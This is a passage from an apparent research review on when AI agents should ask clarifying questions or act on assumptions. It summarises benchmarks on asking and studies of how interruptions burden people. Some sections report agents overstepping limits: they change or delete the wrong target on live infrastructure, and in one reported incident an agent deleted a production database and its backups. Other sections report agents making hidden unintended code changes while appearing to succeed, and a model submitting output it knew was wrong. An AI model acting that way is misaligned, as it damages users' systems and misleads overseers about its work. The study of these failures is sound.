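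Stating an assumption did not protect quality. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports in which the agent had noticed nothing. In one example, a question about how temperature affects a particular species of fungus became a question about "a fungus". The agent explained its interpretation in the report, but the report covered the wrong organisms and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

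This doesn't mean that stating assumptions makes reports worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents noticed the most serious gaps and missed milder ones, for which a plausible guess was good enough. They give no comparable quality score for asking. Nobody replied to the stated assumptions, so the study doesn't test the effect of letting the person correct them. Its most useful result for a designer may be that missing preferences usually did less harm than missing scope or terminology. For example, an agent can more safely guess the format of a medical report than which patients it should cover.

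The kind of missing detail also affects whether a person is likely to notice the mistake. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that when a task's goal was missing or ambiguous, agents' completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points, and a person would probably notice unfinished work. When a constraint was missing or ambiguous, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. An agent that doesn't know the traveller's budget can still produce a complete and attractive itinerary, and the traveller may not notice that it is over budget.

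Errors of this kind are hard to find in a long result. Shen and colleagues describe a data scientist who receives a finished analysis with hundreds of lines of code and overlooks its incorrect assumptions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents made unintended changes to code in up to 59% of cases while appearing to complete their tasks, and that checks of the final result missed such misbehaviour. Even when people see an agent's suggestion, they may defer to it. A short list of assumptions at the top of the result would probably help, but only with assumptions the agent can identify.

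### Guessing on live systems

Some mistakes leave no time for a correction. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine infrastructure jobs, such as deleting old files, undoing a software release or silencing an alert. The study had 69 tasks based on documented incidents, software flaws or tool behaviour, each written in 32 versions, for 2,208 requests in all. The versions differed in how clearly they described the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. The agents worked in isolated test environments and could act without confirmation.

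When the agents acted, they crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination of model and software. Crossing a boundary meant changing the wrong thing or doing more than the job required. The paper's abstract presents these figures as shares of all runs, but the full results show they exclude runs where the agent took no action. Across all runs, the share was 27.0% to 46.3%.

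An unclear target was the main problem. When the request named the target exactly, 67.9% of the agents' attempts were correct and stayed within bounds. When it used a phrase like "the old one" that fit several candidates, the share fell to 8.6%. The agents usually picked a plausible candidate and went ahead. Being vague about the action did less harm, lowering the share from 50.9% to 29.4%.

Supporters of acting on assumptions could fairly object that this test doesn't meet their conditions. Many of the actions would be hard to undo on a real system, and nobody was there to see an assumption or correct it. But an agent that follows this approach has to recognise when the conditions don't hold, and these agents didn't. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained job and in 64.0% when it described a shared or live system. Two of the three models were small and inexpensive,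 so stronger models may judge the danger better.

The surrounding software also affected how often a model asked. The same small OpenAI model asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode, another program. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a ready-made action.

They also cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent working on a test system reportedly deleted the live database and its backups. A confirmation request might have prevented this, but only if someone had read it carefully. Ji and colleagues quote a figure from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests.

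### Which tasks suit this approach

Acting on an assumption suits work that the person will inspect anyway and the agent can easily redo, such as a first draft of a letter, a chart, a shortlist of flights, or a code change that has tests and isn't yet live. It works best when the missing detail is a preference whose effect is easy to see, such as tone or layout, and when the person knows the subject well enough to spot a mistake.

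Acting on an assumption is a poor choice when the missing detail is a limit, such as a budget or an allergy, that the finished result could break without the person noticing. It is even worse when the agent isn't sure of the target of a payment, a deletion, a message to someone else or a change to a shared system.

Many tasks mix steps that can be undone with steps that can't, so the agent doesn't have to follow one policy throughout. It can compare flights, choose one and fill in the booking form on its assumptions, then list those assumptions and ask once before it pays. Asking only before irreversible steps may add few interruptions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the individual actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, though nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where work is unusually easy to undo.

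## How much a question costs the person

Every rule for deciding when to ask needs a figure for the interruption cost, and designers, including Macke and Dong and their colleagues, have mostly just picked one. Nobody has a better figure because, as experiments with people show, a question can burden a person in several ways that don't rise and fall together.

A question takes the person time to read and answer. They may also lose their place in their own work and need a while to find it again. Frequent questions can be stressful even for someone who keeps up with the work. They can also irritate the person, who may then trust the agent less or stop using it. When several agents share one person, a question about one task uses up attention that another task may need. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this situation.

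### Speed, stress and timing in office work

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, most of them German students, play a personnel manager with a full inbox. Each person answered three batches of 12 emails, one of them without interruption. During the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes, either with a question about personnel or with an unrelated one, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

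| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (scale of 1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Time pressure | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Effort | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

The interrupted people worked faster and made no more mistakes than the uninterrupted ones, but they felt worse. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to make room for the time they expect to lose. The minutes in the table exclude time spent dealing with the supervisor, so they don't show that interruptions saved time overall. Related questions were about as stressful as unrelated ones, so an agent can't assume a question is harmless because it concerns the current task. But the interrupted people were asked a question every two minutes, which is far more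 often than most agents ask.

*Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper that Robert Marsh co-wrote, reports the opposite pattern, in which interruptions slowed people down but had no effect on stress. Perhaps people can choose whether to work more slowly or accept more stress, depending on the task and the incentives. Either way, researchers who measure only speed or only stress could easily conclude that interruptions do no harm.

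The moment of the interruption matters too. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, showed 25 people recordings of computer tasks and asked them to mark where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be at the boundaries most viewers marked, such as just after correcting a spelling mistake, and the worst would be in the middle of a step, such as while typing the correction. Sixteen other people then edited documents, summarised video clips and searched for publications. Occasionally, a news item filled the screen, and they had to choose a headline for it.

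Annoyance was 56% higher at the predicted worst moments to interrupt people than at the best ones, frustration was 49% higher and time pressure was 55% higher. People rated the application as 43% more respectful of their task at the best moments. Adamczyk and Bailey found no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly people returned to them, though their log recorded only whole seconds. Part of the annoyance arose because the news item covered the clip at the worst moment in the video task.

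In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 15 professional developers spent five days using an assistant that offered unrequested advice on code quality. They engaged with 52% of the offers that appeared just after they had committed a finished piece of code. They dismissed 62% of those that appeared after they had turned down one of the AI's edits, although some may have been reacting to the poor edit rather than the timing. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), programmers engaged with 53.3% of 398 unrequested interventions and ignored or missed 34.7%, while 12.1% disrupted their work. Both studies tested suggestions, which a busy person can ignore, whereas an agent may be unable to continue if its question is ignored.

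### A robot that asks where the person is going

*Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct measurement of the burden that goal questions put on the person. The same group had created the tool-fetching task, and here they recreated it in a room eight metres by eight. Each of the four stations had a label of three shapes, such as a cross, a triangle and a pentagon, and needed a pen of a different colour. The 30 participants, aged 18 to 22, had 30 seconds to memorise their station and ten words from one category, such as fruits or cities. They then walked to the station in time with a metronome, took the pen from a wheeled robot and wrote down the words they remembered.

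Participants believed that the robot was reacting to them. In fact, a hidden operator steered it through a fixed script. After a round without questions, each participant completed 15 more in random order. In each of these, the robot asked one question, and the rounds differed in three respects:

- **Distance.** The robot asked from 1.2, 3, 4.2 or 5 metres away.
- **Timing.** It asked at the start of the walk or in the middle.
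- **Wording.** It named a whole station ("Are you going to the cross-triangle-pentagon station?"), named a single shape ("Are you going to a station with a cross?") or asked an open question ("What station are you going to?").

The table compares each condition with the round without questions.

| Condition | Words recalled out of 10 | Significantly less helpful | Significantly more distracting |
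|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 7.53 | | |
| From 1.2 m | 7.49 | Yes | No |
| From 3 m | 7.56 | Yes | No |
| From 4.2 m | 7.54 | Yes | No |
| From 5 m | 7.58 | Yes | Yes |
| At the start | 7.58 | Yes | No |
| In the middle | 7.52 | Yes | No |
| Whole station | 7.57 | Yes | No |
| Single shape | 7.49 | Yes | No |
| Open question | 7.54 | Yes | Yes |

Recall hardly changed. The only significant change was at five metres, where the share of the words people wrote down that were on the list fell from 97.9% to 95.7%. (The paper also reports an "accuracy" of about 52%, which didn't fall significantly, but that figure can't be right under the paper's own definition, given its other figures.) People nevertheless rated the robot as less helpful in every condition where it asked something. The differences were often less than one point on a five-point scale, and Mannem and colleagues suspect they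 were small because each exchange lasted only about five seconds.

The result for the open question complicates the case for asking it early. In the simulated task, "What is your goal?" takes one step and reveals the whole goal. But to answer it, a person trying to remember ten words has to recall three shapes and say them aloud, which is harder than answering yes or no. The robot spoke at the same volume throughout, sometimes with people talking in the background, so the effect of distance may be due to difficulty hearing it from five metres. The effect of timing is also hard to isolate, because the robot asked at the start only when it was 1.2 metres away.

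The ratings are difficult to interpret for two reasons. First, the round without questions always came first, so participants may have been more alert in it, as Mannem and colleagues acknowledge. But participants may also have become better at memorising with practice, which could have hidden a real loss of recall in the later rounds. Second, the paper's account of the procedure introduces the robot only after the first round, while other passages describe a robot that was present but asked nothing, so it is unclear what participants were comparing the questioning robot with.

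The robot also brought the right pen whatever the participant answered, even if the answer was wrong, so its questions had no visible benefit. In real use, a robot that didn't ask would sometimes bring the wrong pen, and people might well prefer one that asks to one that makes them wait for a second trip. The questionnaire also covered whether the teammate's question had been distracting and whether the information given to the teammate had been effective, which makes little sense after a round without a question.

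The study is therefore fairly good evidence that one short question does little harm to a person's memory for something else, but much weaker evidence that people dislike helpful questions.

### When questions make people check less

Questions can also make people feel better about an agent, which has its own drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to each make three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment, with an AI assistant. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before it answered. One of the assistant's three answers met every stated requirement, and the other two each broke one.

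The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the assistant's answers, asked for fewer changes and more often accepted an answer unchanged, even when it contained a mistake. Their general trust in the assistant didn't change, so a survey about trust would not have detected the effect.

People were most likely to overlook a mistake in the part of the decision that a question had covered. For instance, someone buying a smart lock might say that they wanted a professional to install it. An answer that arranged this could seem right even if it missed the one-week deadline in the original request. Zheng and colleagues can't tell how much of this effect came from the questions themselves, because the people who answered questions also received answers tailored to their preferences, as usually happens in practice.

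An agent that asks about one detail and assumes the rest is acting safely only if the person is likely to notice a wrong assumption. A well-chosen question seems to make the person less likely to notice one.

### A price for each question

Counting questions is the easiest way to measure their burden, but it treats a good question and a pointless one alike. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, propose a measure that charges more for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking. The user-attention cost of a conversation is

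A = Σ_q [1 + e(q) + w(q)]

e(q) = 1 − r(q)/20

w(q) = 1 − v(q)/10

The sum covers every optional question q. A language model judge rates how easy each question is to read, r(q), from 0 to 20, and how valuable it is, v(q), from 0 to 10. A question scores high for value only if its answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it and the user can supply it. The judge is given the conversation up to the question but not the reply.

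Each question therefore costs between 1 and 3 units. One that scores 16 for readability and 8 for value costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. If an agent asks a customer with only one order which order they mean, the question might be just as readable but score only 1 for value, so it would cost 1 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.1 units.

Two professional annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, to check whether the measure matches people's impressions. Leaving out ties, they judged the conversation with the higher attention cost to be more tiring 75% of the time. The value score alone matched their judgments almost as often, at 73.6%. Readability alone matched them 57.3% of the time, and the number of words in the questions 56.7%, neither clearly better than chance. So the annotators seem to have minded pointless questions more than long ones, which is one more reason to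 doubt that the ratings of Mannem's robot would apply to a robot whose questions were useful.

The comparison is limited because the annotators read transcripts of conversations with simulated users and never had to answer a question themselves. Zhang and colleagues also chose pairs that differed by at least half a unit in cost, and most of that difference came from the value score, so an effect of readability would have been hard to detect.

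### What agents lose with only one to three questions

Zhang and colleagues then gave agents an interruption budget, a fixed limit on the number of optional questions per task. They tested eight models on 382 customer-service and shopping tasks in which simulated users revealed details only when asked. Identity checks and confirmations that company policy required didn't count towards the limit, and a message containing several questions counted once. With no limit, agents asked an average of 2.84 optional questions per task.

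| Limit | Attention cost saved | Task reward (out of 100) | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |
| 1 | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| No limit | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

The paper's abstract highlights that agents kept 86% to 94% of the total reward. This makes strict limits on questions look better than they are, because agents that asked nothing already earned 72% of the total. The last column better shows what agents lose under a limit. Agents allowed a single question lost about half of the reward that asking could add.

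Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much the person values their attention. Zhang and colleagues subtract a price λ for each unit of attention cost:

utility = reward − λ · A

When limited to three questions, agents lost 2.8 points of reward and saved about 1.6 units of the person's attention, or roughly 1.8 points per unit saved. When limited to one question, they lost about 2.2 points per unit. A limit on questions therefore benefits a person who would give up more than about two points of reward, or 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, to save one unit of attention.

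Suppose reward is the chance of the task succeeding and a failure wastes half an hour of the person's time. Two points are then worth 36 seconds. Since an average question costs about 1.6 units, a question beyond the limit is worth asking if it bothers the person less than losing about a minute would. Plenty of questions pass that test for someone already talking to the agent, but very few would for a surgeon in the middle of an operation.

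The results vary widely between tasks. In shopping, one message kept 93% of the gain from asking, probably because a shopper can answer several questions about size, colour and price at once. In the three customer-service domains, one message kept only 20% to 35%. Agents also sent more than three required messages per task, besides their optional questions. If each required message also counts as one unit of burden, the savings fall from 73%, 52% and 36% to 38%, 27% and 17%. On a separate set of research tasks, limits of one to eight questions reduced the demand on the person's attention by only 16% on average, with a loss of 3.1 points.

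Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention cost in customer service by 16%, much less than a fixed limit did. But a stated limit can also encourage questions. In the shopping tasks, agents allowed three questions had a 10% higher attention cost than agents with no limit.

### Choosing which questions to ask

A limit controls the number of questions but not their quality, so Zhang and colleagues added a review step. Before the agent sends an optional question, a second call to the same model compares it with the user's earlier replies, stored word for word, and with notes on what the agent has already looked up. That call then approves the question, replaces it with a better one or blocks it.

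With the same limits, giving the reviewer a memory reduced attention cost by a further 13% and reward by 0.8 points. The reviewer then removed 20% of the questions the judge had scored 4 or below for value, but only 5% of those scored 8 or above. Without the memory, it removed good and bad questions alike. In telecom support, for example, 36% of one model's questions about the customer's phone line were repeats when the reviewer had no memory, compared with 1% when it had the full record.

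The review worked badly in the shopping tasks because the reviewer confused the options on a product page with the shopper's preferences. A list of available waist sizes doesn't reveal which one the shopper wears, but the reviewer often blocked the question as if it did. A revised rule requiring a specific reason for each block raised reward in these tasks by 5.2 points on the three models tested. The benefit of review also depends on how much the user volunteers. With one model and a limit of one question, review raised reward by 11.7 points when the simulated user revealed only what the agent asked for. With the benchmarks' original instructions, under which the agents needed fewer questions, review lowered reward by 2.5 points.

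The choice of model mattered more than the limit or the review. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained between 7 and 8 points of reward per unit of attention cost, while no other model gained more than 3.3. In telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A model's skill at the task poorly predicted its gain per unit of attention cost. The model with the second-highest reward without questions ranked sixth of eight on that measure.

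With a penalty of three points per unit, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one. The agents that waste the least of the person's attention should therefore be allowed the most questions.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a value-of-information rule, adapted from Dong and colleagues, in which the agent asks only if the expected benefit exceeds a threshold. Agents with this rule incurred 4% more attention cost and earned 2 points less reward than agents with no rule. In a follow-up with three GPT models, the researchers combined the rule with a fixed limit. These agents asked about as many questions as agents with only the limit, but the judge rated their questions 8.8 points lower on a 100-point scale, and the agents earned 4.6 points less reward for the same attention cost.

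The adaptation probably explains the poor result. It measured how much an answer would raise the agent's confidence in its leading interpretation of the request, so it didn't account for what was at stake or whether the answer would change the agent's next action. Among the questions that the rule approved, the estimated value of a question also had zero correlation with the judge's rating. The original version of the rule let some questions through after two rejections, but enforcing it strictly didn't help. The result is a reason for caution about relying on a language model's own probabilities, not evidence against comparing a question's benefit with its cost.

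### Why permission prompts are a different case

Many of the complaints that agents interrupt too often are about permission prompts, in which the agent has chosen an action and asks whether it may go ahead. Ji and colleagues quote a 93% approval rate for Claude Code, a figure that appears in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the rate as 97%.

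Even so, people do care what agents ask them. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan shows how the agent has understood the job, so the person can correct a misunderstanding of the goal. A routine permission prompt is mostly a question about whether a command is safe, and the answer is nearly always yes.

People may pay less attention to permission prompts when an agent asks too often. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so each approval may have made testers a little less careful with the next. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that check as the new default. The testers also weren't working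 on their own code, so developers with something to lose might be more careful.

An automatic check can take over many decisions about safety, but it can't supply a missing goal. Anthropic gives the example of a user who said "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Asking for permission to delete that job would have helped only if the user noticed the wrong name, after approving a long run of earlier prompts without reading them. The question "Which job do you mean?" takes a little longer to answer, but the user has to read it and can't just click "approve".

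## Whether agents notice that something is missing

An agent can ask "Which job do you mean?" only if it notices that more than one job fits the request. If it gives all its probability to one goal, the value-of-information formula returns zero however high the stakes, because no answer could change its plan. An agent that watches first has the same problem when the right goal isn't among those it is considering. Stating assumptions doesn't help, because the agent can't state one it hasn't noticed, and neither does relying on the person to teach, because the person usually can't see what the agent has misunderstood. So the choice between the four views matters much less for an agent that doesn't notice gaps.

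Researchers can't observe noticing directly, so they hide a detail and record whether the agent asks for it. An agent that doesn't ask may have missed the gap, or it may have noticed it and guessed anyway, and these two failures need different remedies.

### Obstacles that appear during the work

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, hid details so that an agent would usually discover the gap only after starting the job. The team, at the AI data company Scale AI, took 150 programming tasks and 150 database questions that leading models could mostly solve. Annotators then put three to five obstacles into each, 1,131 in all:

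- **Missing information (42%).** A question about "quick pit stops" doesn't say how short a stop must be to count as quick.
- **Ambiguous requests (36%).** A question about countries in the Middle East could cover several different lists.
- **Contradictions (22%).** A request for statistics on schools in northern California names schools in southern California.

The agent must not be able to guess the answer to an obstacle or find it in the files, and resolving one obstacle must not reveal another. Trinh and colleagues also ran agents on every task and kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time when they couldn't ask questions, and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when it had all the answers.

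An agent that reads "quick pit stops" may reasonably expect the database to define the term until it looks and finds no definition. To confirm this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and a way to ask for clarification, but no access to the database. It found 11% of the obstacles, compared with 61% when it could explore. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of what it needs to know.

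The agent asks by calling a tool named ask_human. A language model (Llama-3.3-70B) then compares the question with the list of obstacles. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". An overly broad question counts as irrelevant, and a question that covers two obstacles gets an answer to one at most. A real colleague would be more forgiving, so the test is somewhat harsh on an agent that notices a problem but describes it vaguely.

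### Scoring the questions as well as the result

To penalise both over-asking and under-asking, Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions with a measure they call Ask-F1:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = obstacles resolved / all obstacles

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In one example, an agent facing five obstacles asks 50 questions and resolves four of the obstacles. Its precision is 4/50, or 8%, and its recall is 4/5, or 80%. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. This is much closer to the lower number than the simple average, 44%.

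| Questions asked | Obstacles resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Could pass the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 of 5 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% | No |
| 50 | 5 of 5 | 10% | 100% | 18.2% | Yes |
| 1 | 1 of 5 | 100% | 20% | 33.3% | No |
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes |

The second and third rows show a weakness in the formula, which scores an agent that asks one good question and then fails higher than an agent that asks 50 questions and can succeed. Some people would prefer the first agent and some the second, depending on how much an interruption disrupts them, but the formula ranks the two the same way for everyone. The score is best read alongside the pass rate.

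### How far the first models fell

The original study tested four models. A pass means that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database questions** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
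| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| **Programming** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

*HiL-Dynamics*, a follow-up from May, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), rounds this to a fall from 80–90% with full information to about 30% with partial information and a tool for asking. The results in the table are a little worse, since Opus 4.6, the best of the four models, passed about 24% of all tasks when it had to ask.

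Part of the fall occurs because an agent must resolve every obstacle to pass. If it has an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four obstacles, it resolves all four in only 14% of attempts and succeeds at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to what Opus 4.6 achieved on database questions. In everyday work, an agent can guess some missing details and still succeed despite getting others wrong, so the same rate of noticing would cause fewer failures.

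Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs without any sign of doubt. Asked to find badges for mentorship, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, GPT-5.4 built its query on a database column that, according to the documentation, didn't exist.

Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed the problem. On the database questions, the classifier found 20 failures in which the model pursued the wrong objective or made something up when it could have asked. In eight of them, the model had clear evidence that its output was wrong but submitted it anyway. The numbers are small, but they show that an agent can detect a gap and still not ask.

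### What instructions and training can change

The follow-up tested agents in the software people use, first with its default settings. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed 3% of the tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 7%. Both programs have a built-in way to ask the user questions, but the agents rarely used it, partly because some of the software discourages questions once the agent has started implementing a plan.

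The researchers then added the ask_human tool and detailed instructions on when to ask. The most effective version of the instructions said that the agent must ask and would fail otherwise. With this version, Codex rose to 53% and its average number of questions increased from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code reached only 12% with the same version and 15% with its best one. It responded more to a rule against treating hints in the code as answers.

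Telling an agent to ask doesn't give it any of the missing details, so GPT-5.5 must already have been able to detect many of these gaps. Much of Codex's failure to ask under normal settings therefore came from a tendency to proceed, rather than an inability to notice the gaps. Claude Code's smaller gain is harder to interpret, because its agent may have missed the gaps or relied too much on its own inferences.

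Training can also change the habit. In the original study, Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 tasks of one kind. Each question that found an obstacle added 0.3 to the model's reward, and any other question subtracted 0.1. At the end, the model also received a reward equal to the share of obstacles it had found. In a task with four obstacles, each new find added 0.55 in total, so asking a question raised the expected reward if it had more than about a 15% chance of finding a new obstacle.

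Although that reward strongly favours asking, precision, recall and the pass rate all improved on 30 tasks the model hadn't seen, so it wasn't simply asking more. A model trained only on database questions also improved at programming, and the reverse held too, with smaller gains. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect what it can't resolve. This is plausible, but one model and 30 test tasks of each kind are limited evidence.

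### Current models on the same test

Newer models do far better. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* keeps a running list of results, which in early December 2026 included these:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | Meta | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 76.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | 68.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 65.3 |
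| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 38.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 9.7 |

The scores appear to be pass rates over both kinds of task, because the older GPT models' scores match their pass rates in the paper, not their Ask-F1. The margins of error are four to six points, so the top three models are effectively tied. Muse Wonder now passes about as many tasks when it has to ask as Opus 4.6 passed with full information. The claim that no leading model comes close to its full-information performance was accurate in April but is probably out of date, although nobody has published full-information scores for the new models.

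Some of the rise may have other causes. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each score about 15 points higher on the list than in the paper, and Scale Labs does not explain why. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. The test also tells every agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve. With these instructions, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 score around 40, far higher than they did in Codex and Claude Code with normal settings. A high score therefore shows that an agent can find gaps when told to look for them, but not that it will do so unprompted.

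### Telling important gaps from harmless ones

Noticing every gap would not be enough, because many gaps don't matter. In building their office, coding and tool-use tasks, Pu and colleagues measured the damage each omission did:

1. A language model splits a complete instruction into pieces and rates each 0, 0.5 or 1 for how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it. A piece's priority is criticality × (1 − guessability), so a vital file name that an agent might half guess scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
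2. The method deletes one or two pieces, favouring those with high priority.
3. Agents attempt the shortened task several times. The omission is critical if they always fail, divergent if the results vary and harmless if they always succeed.

The researchers discarded versions in which the deletion had created a different but complete task, such as "Find me all users" when the original specified an age range. They kept 285 versions, of which 121 were critical, 94 divergent and 70 harmless. Running agents is a better check than asking a model whether a request looks ambiguous, but the labels depend on which agents were used, because a stronger agent might infer a detail that these could not.

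Whether a model asked depended strongly on the kind of work. On 100 incomplete coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and the chance to ask raised its pass rate from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and its pass rate stayed at 79%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On 100 tasks that involved using online tools, Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of runs and its pass rate rose from 39% to 71%. Trinh and colleagues offer a likely explanation for their own similar result: models have learned so many common programming patterns that they fill a gap with a standard choice without recognizing it as a gap.

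When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often confidently assumed the wrong thing. Agents may notice the gap more easily when the detail is deleted entirely.

Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the person's availability on the tool-use tasks. When it couldn't ask, its score, the average share of intermediate goals it met, was 39.3%. The table gives the totals for 300 runs.

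| What the agent was told about the person | Questions | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy; interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting in the session, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions when the person was busy and 266 when the person was waiting. Increasing the number from 186 to 266 added only 2.3 points, so the agent could have dropped most of the extra questions with little loss. But reducing it from 186 to 124 lost 6.6 points. The agent was allowed to ask whenever not asking would cause a failure, yet it did not ask some questions that would have prevented failures. One sentence about the person's time changed the number of questions more reliably than it improved the agent's choice of what to ask.

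*From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026), a newer test, suggests that this choice remains difficult. It uses 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts, in which the person knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. A solver program determined which facts would change the best plan, and each task also included similarly worded facts that wouldn't. Four frontier models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. Their first plans were unworkable in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start. The agents did ask questions, but these were only slightly better at finding the facts that mattered than questions chosen without regard to the plan would have been.

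### Searching when only the person can answer

An agent with a search tool can also respond to doubt by continuing to search. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Search Agents Should Ask* with DiscoBench, a set of 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, that contain 463 ambiguities. Each question is a chain of steps, and an ambiguous step might fit several films, product versions or ways of ranking something. A wrong choice at one step sends the rest of the search in the wrong direction. If the agent asks about the ambiguity, a simulated user gives a clue that settles it.

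| Model | Correct, no reminder | Correct, reminded that questions may be ambiguous | Correct on unambiguous versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1% | 50.2% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 53.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.5% | 38.9% | 74.4% |
| Hunyuan-3.0-Preview | 16.1% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 15.2% | 42.9% |

The reminder recovered less than a third of the performance these models lost to ambiguity. It helped them less than the strongest instructions helped Codex, possibly because a search agent nearly always finds something that looks like an answer.

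Tao and colleagues then compared what nine models did at the ambiguous steps. Agents that searched and then asked got the step right 93.4% of the time on average, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed after little searching and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly before guessing. More searching went with slightly worse results in eight of the nine models. Tao and colleagues infer that the agents had seen several candidates and were unsure, but didn't ask. This may well be right, but agents probably also search longest at the hardest steps, which would lower the success rate of repeated searching even if the searching did no harm. The large advantage of asking is less surprising, because in this test the person's clue always resolves the ambiguity.

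The agents detected factual errors in a question more easily than ambiguous names or criteria. A false statement conflicts with the search results, whereas searching for an ambiguous name returns a plausible page about the wrong thing. Detecting a gap and phrasing a question also proved to be separate skills. Without a reminder, Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 94.7% of them were on target. MiniMax-M2.7 asked almost nine times as often, and 78.6% of its questions were on target.

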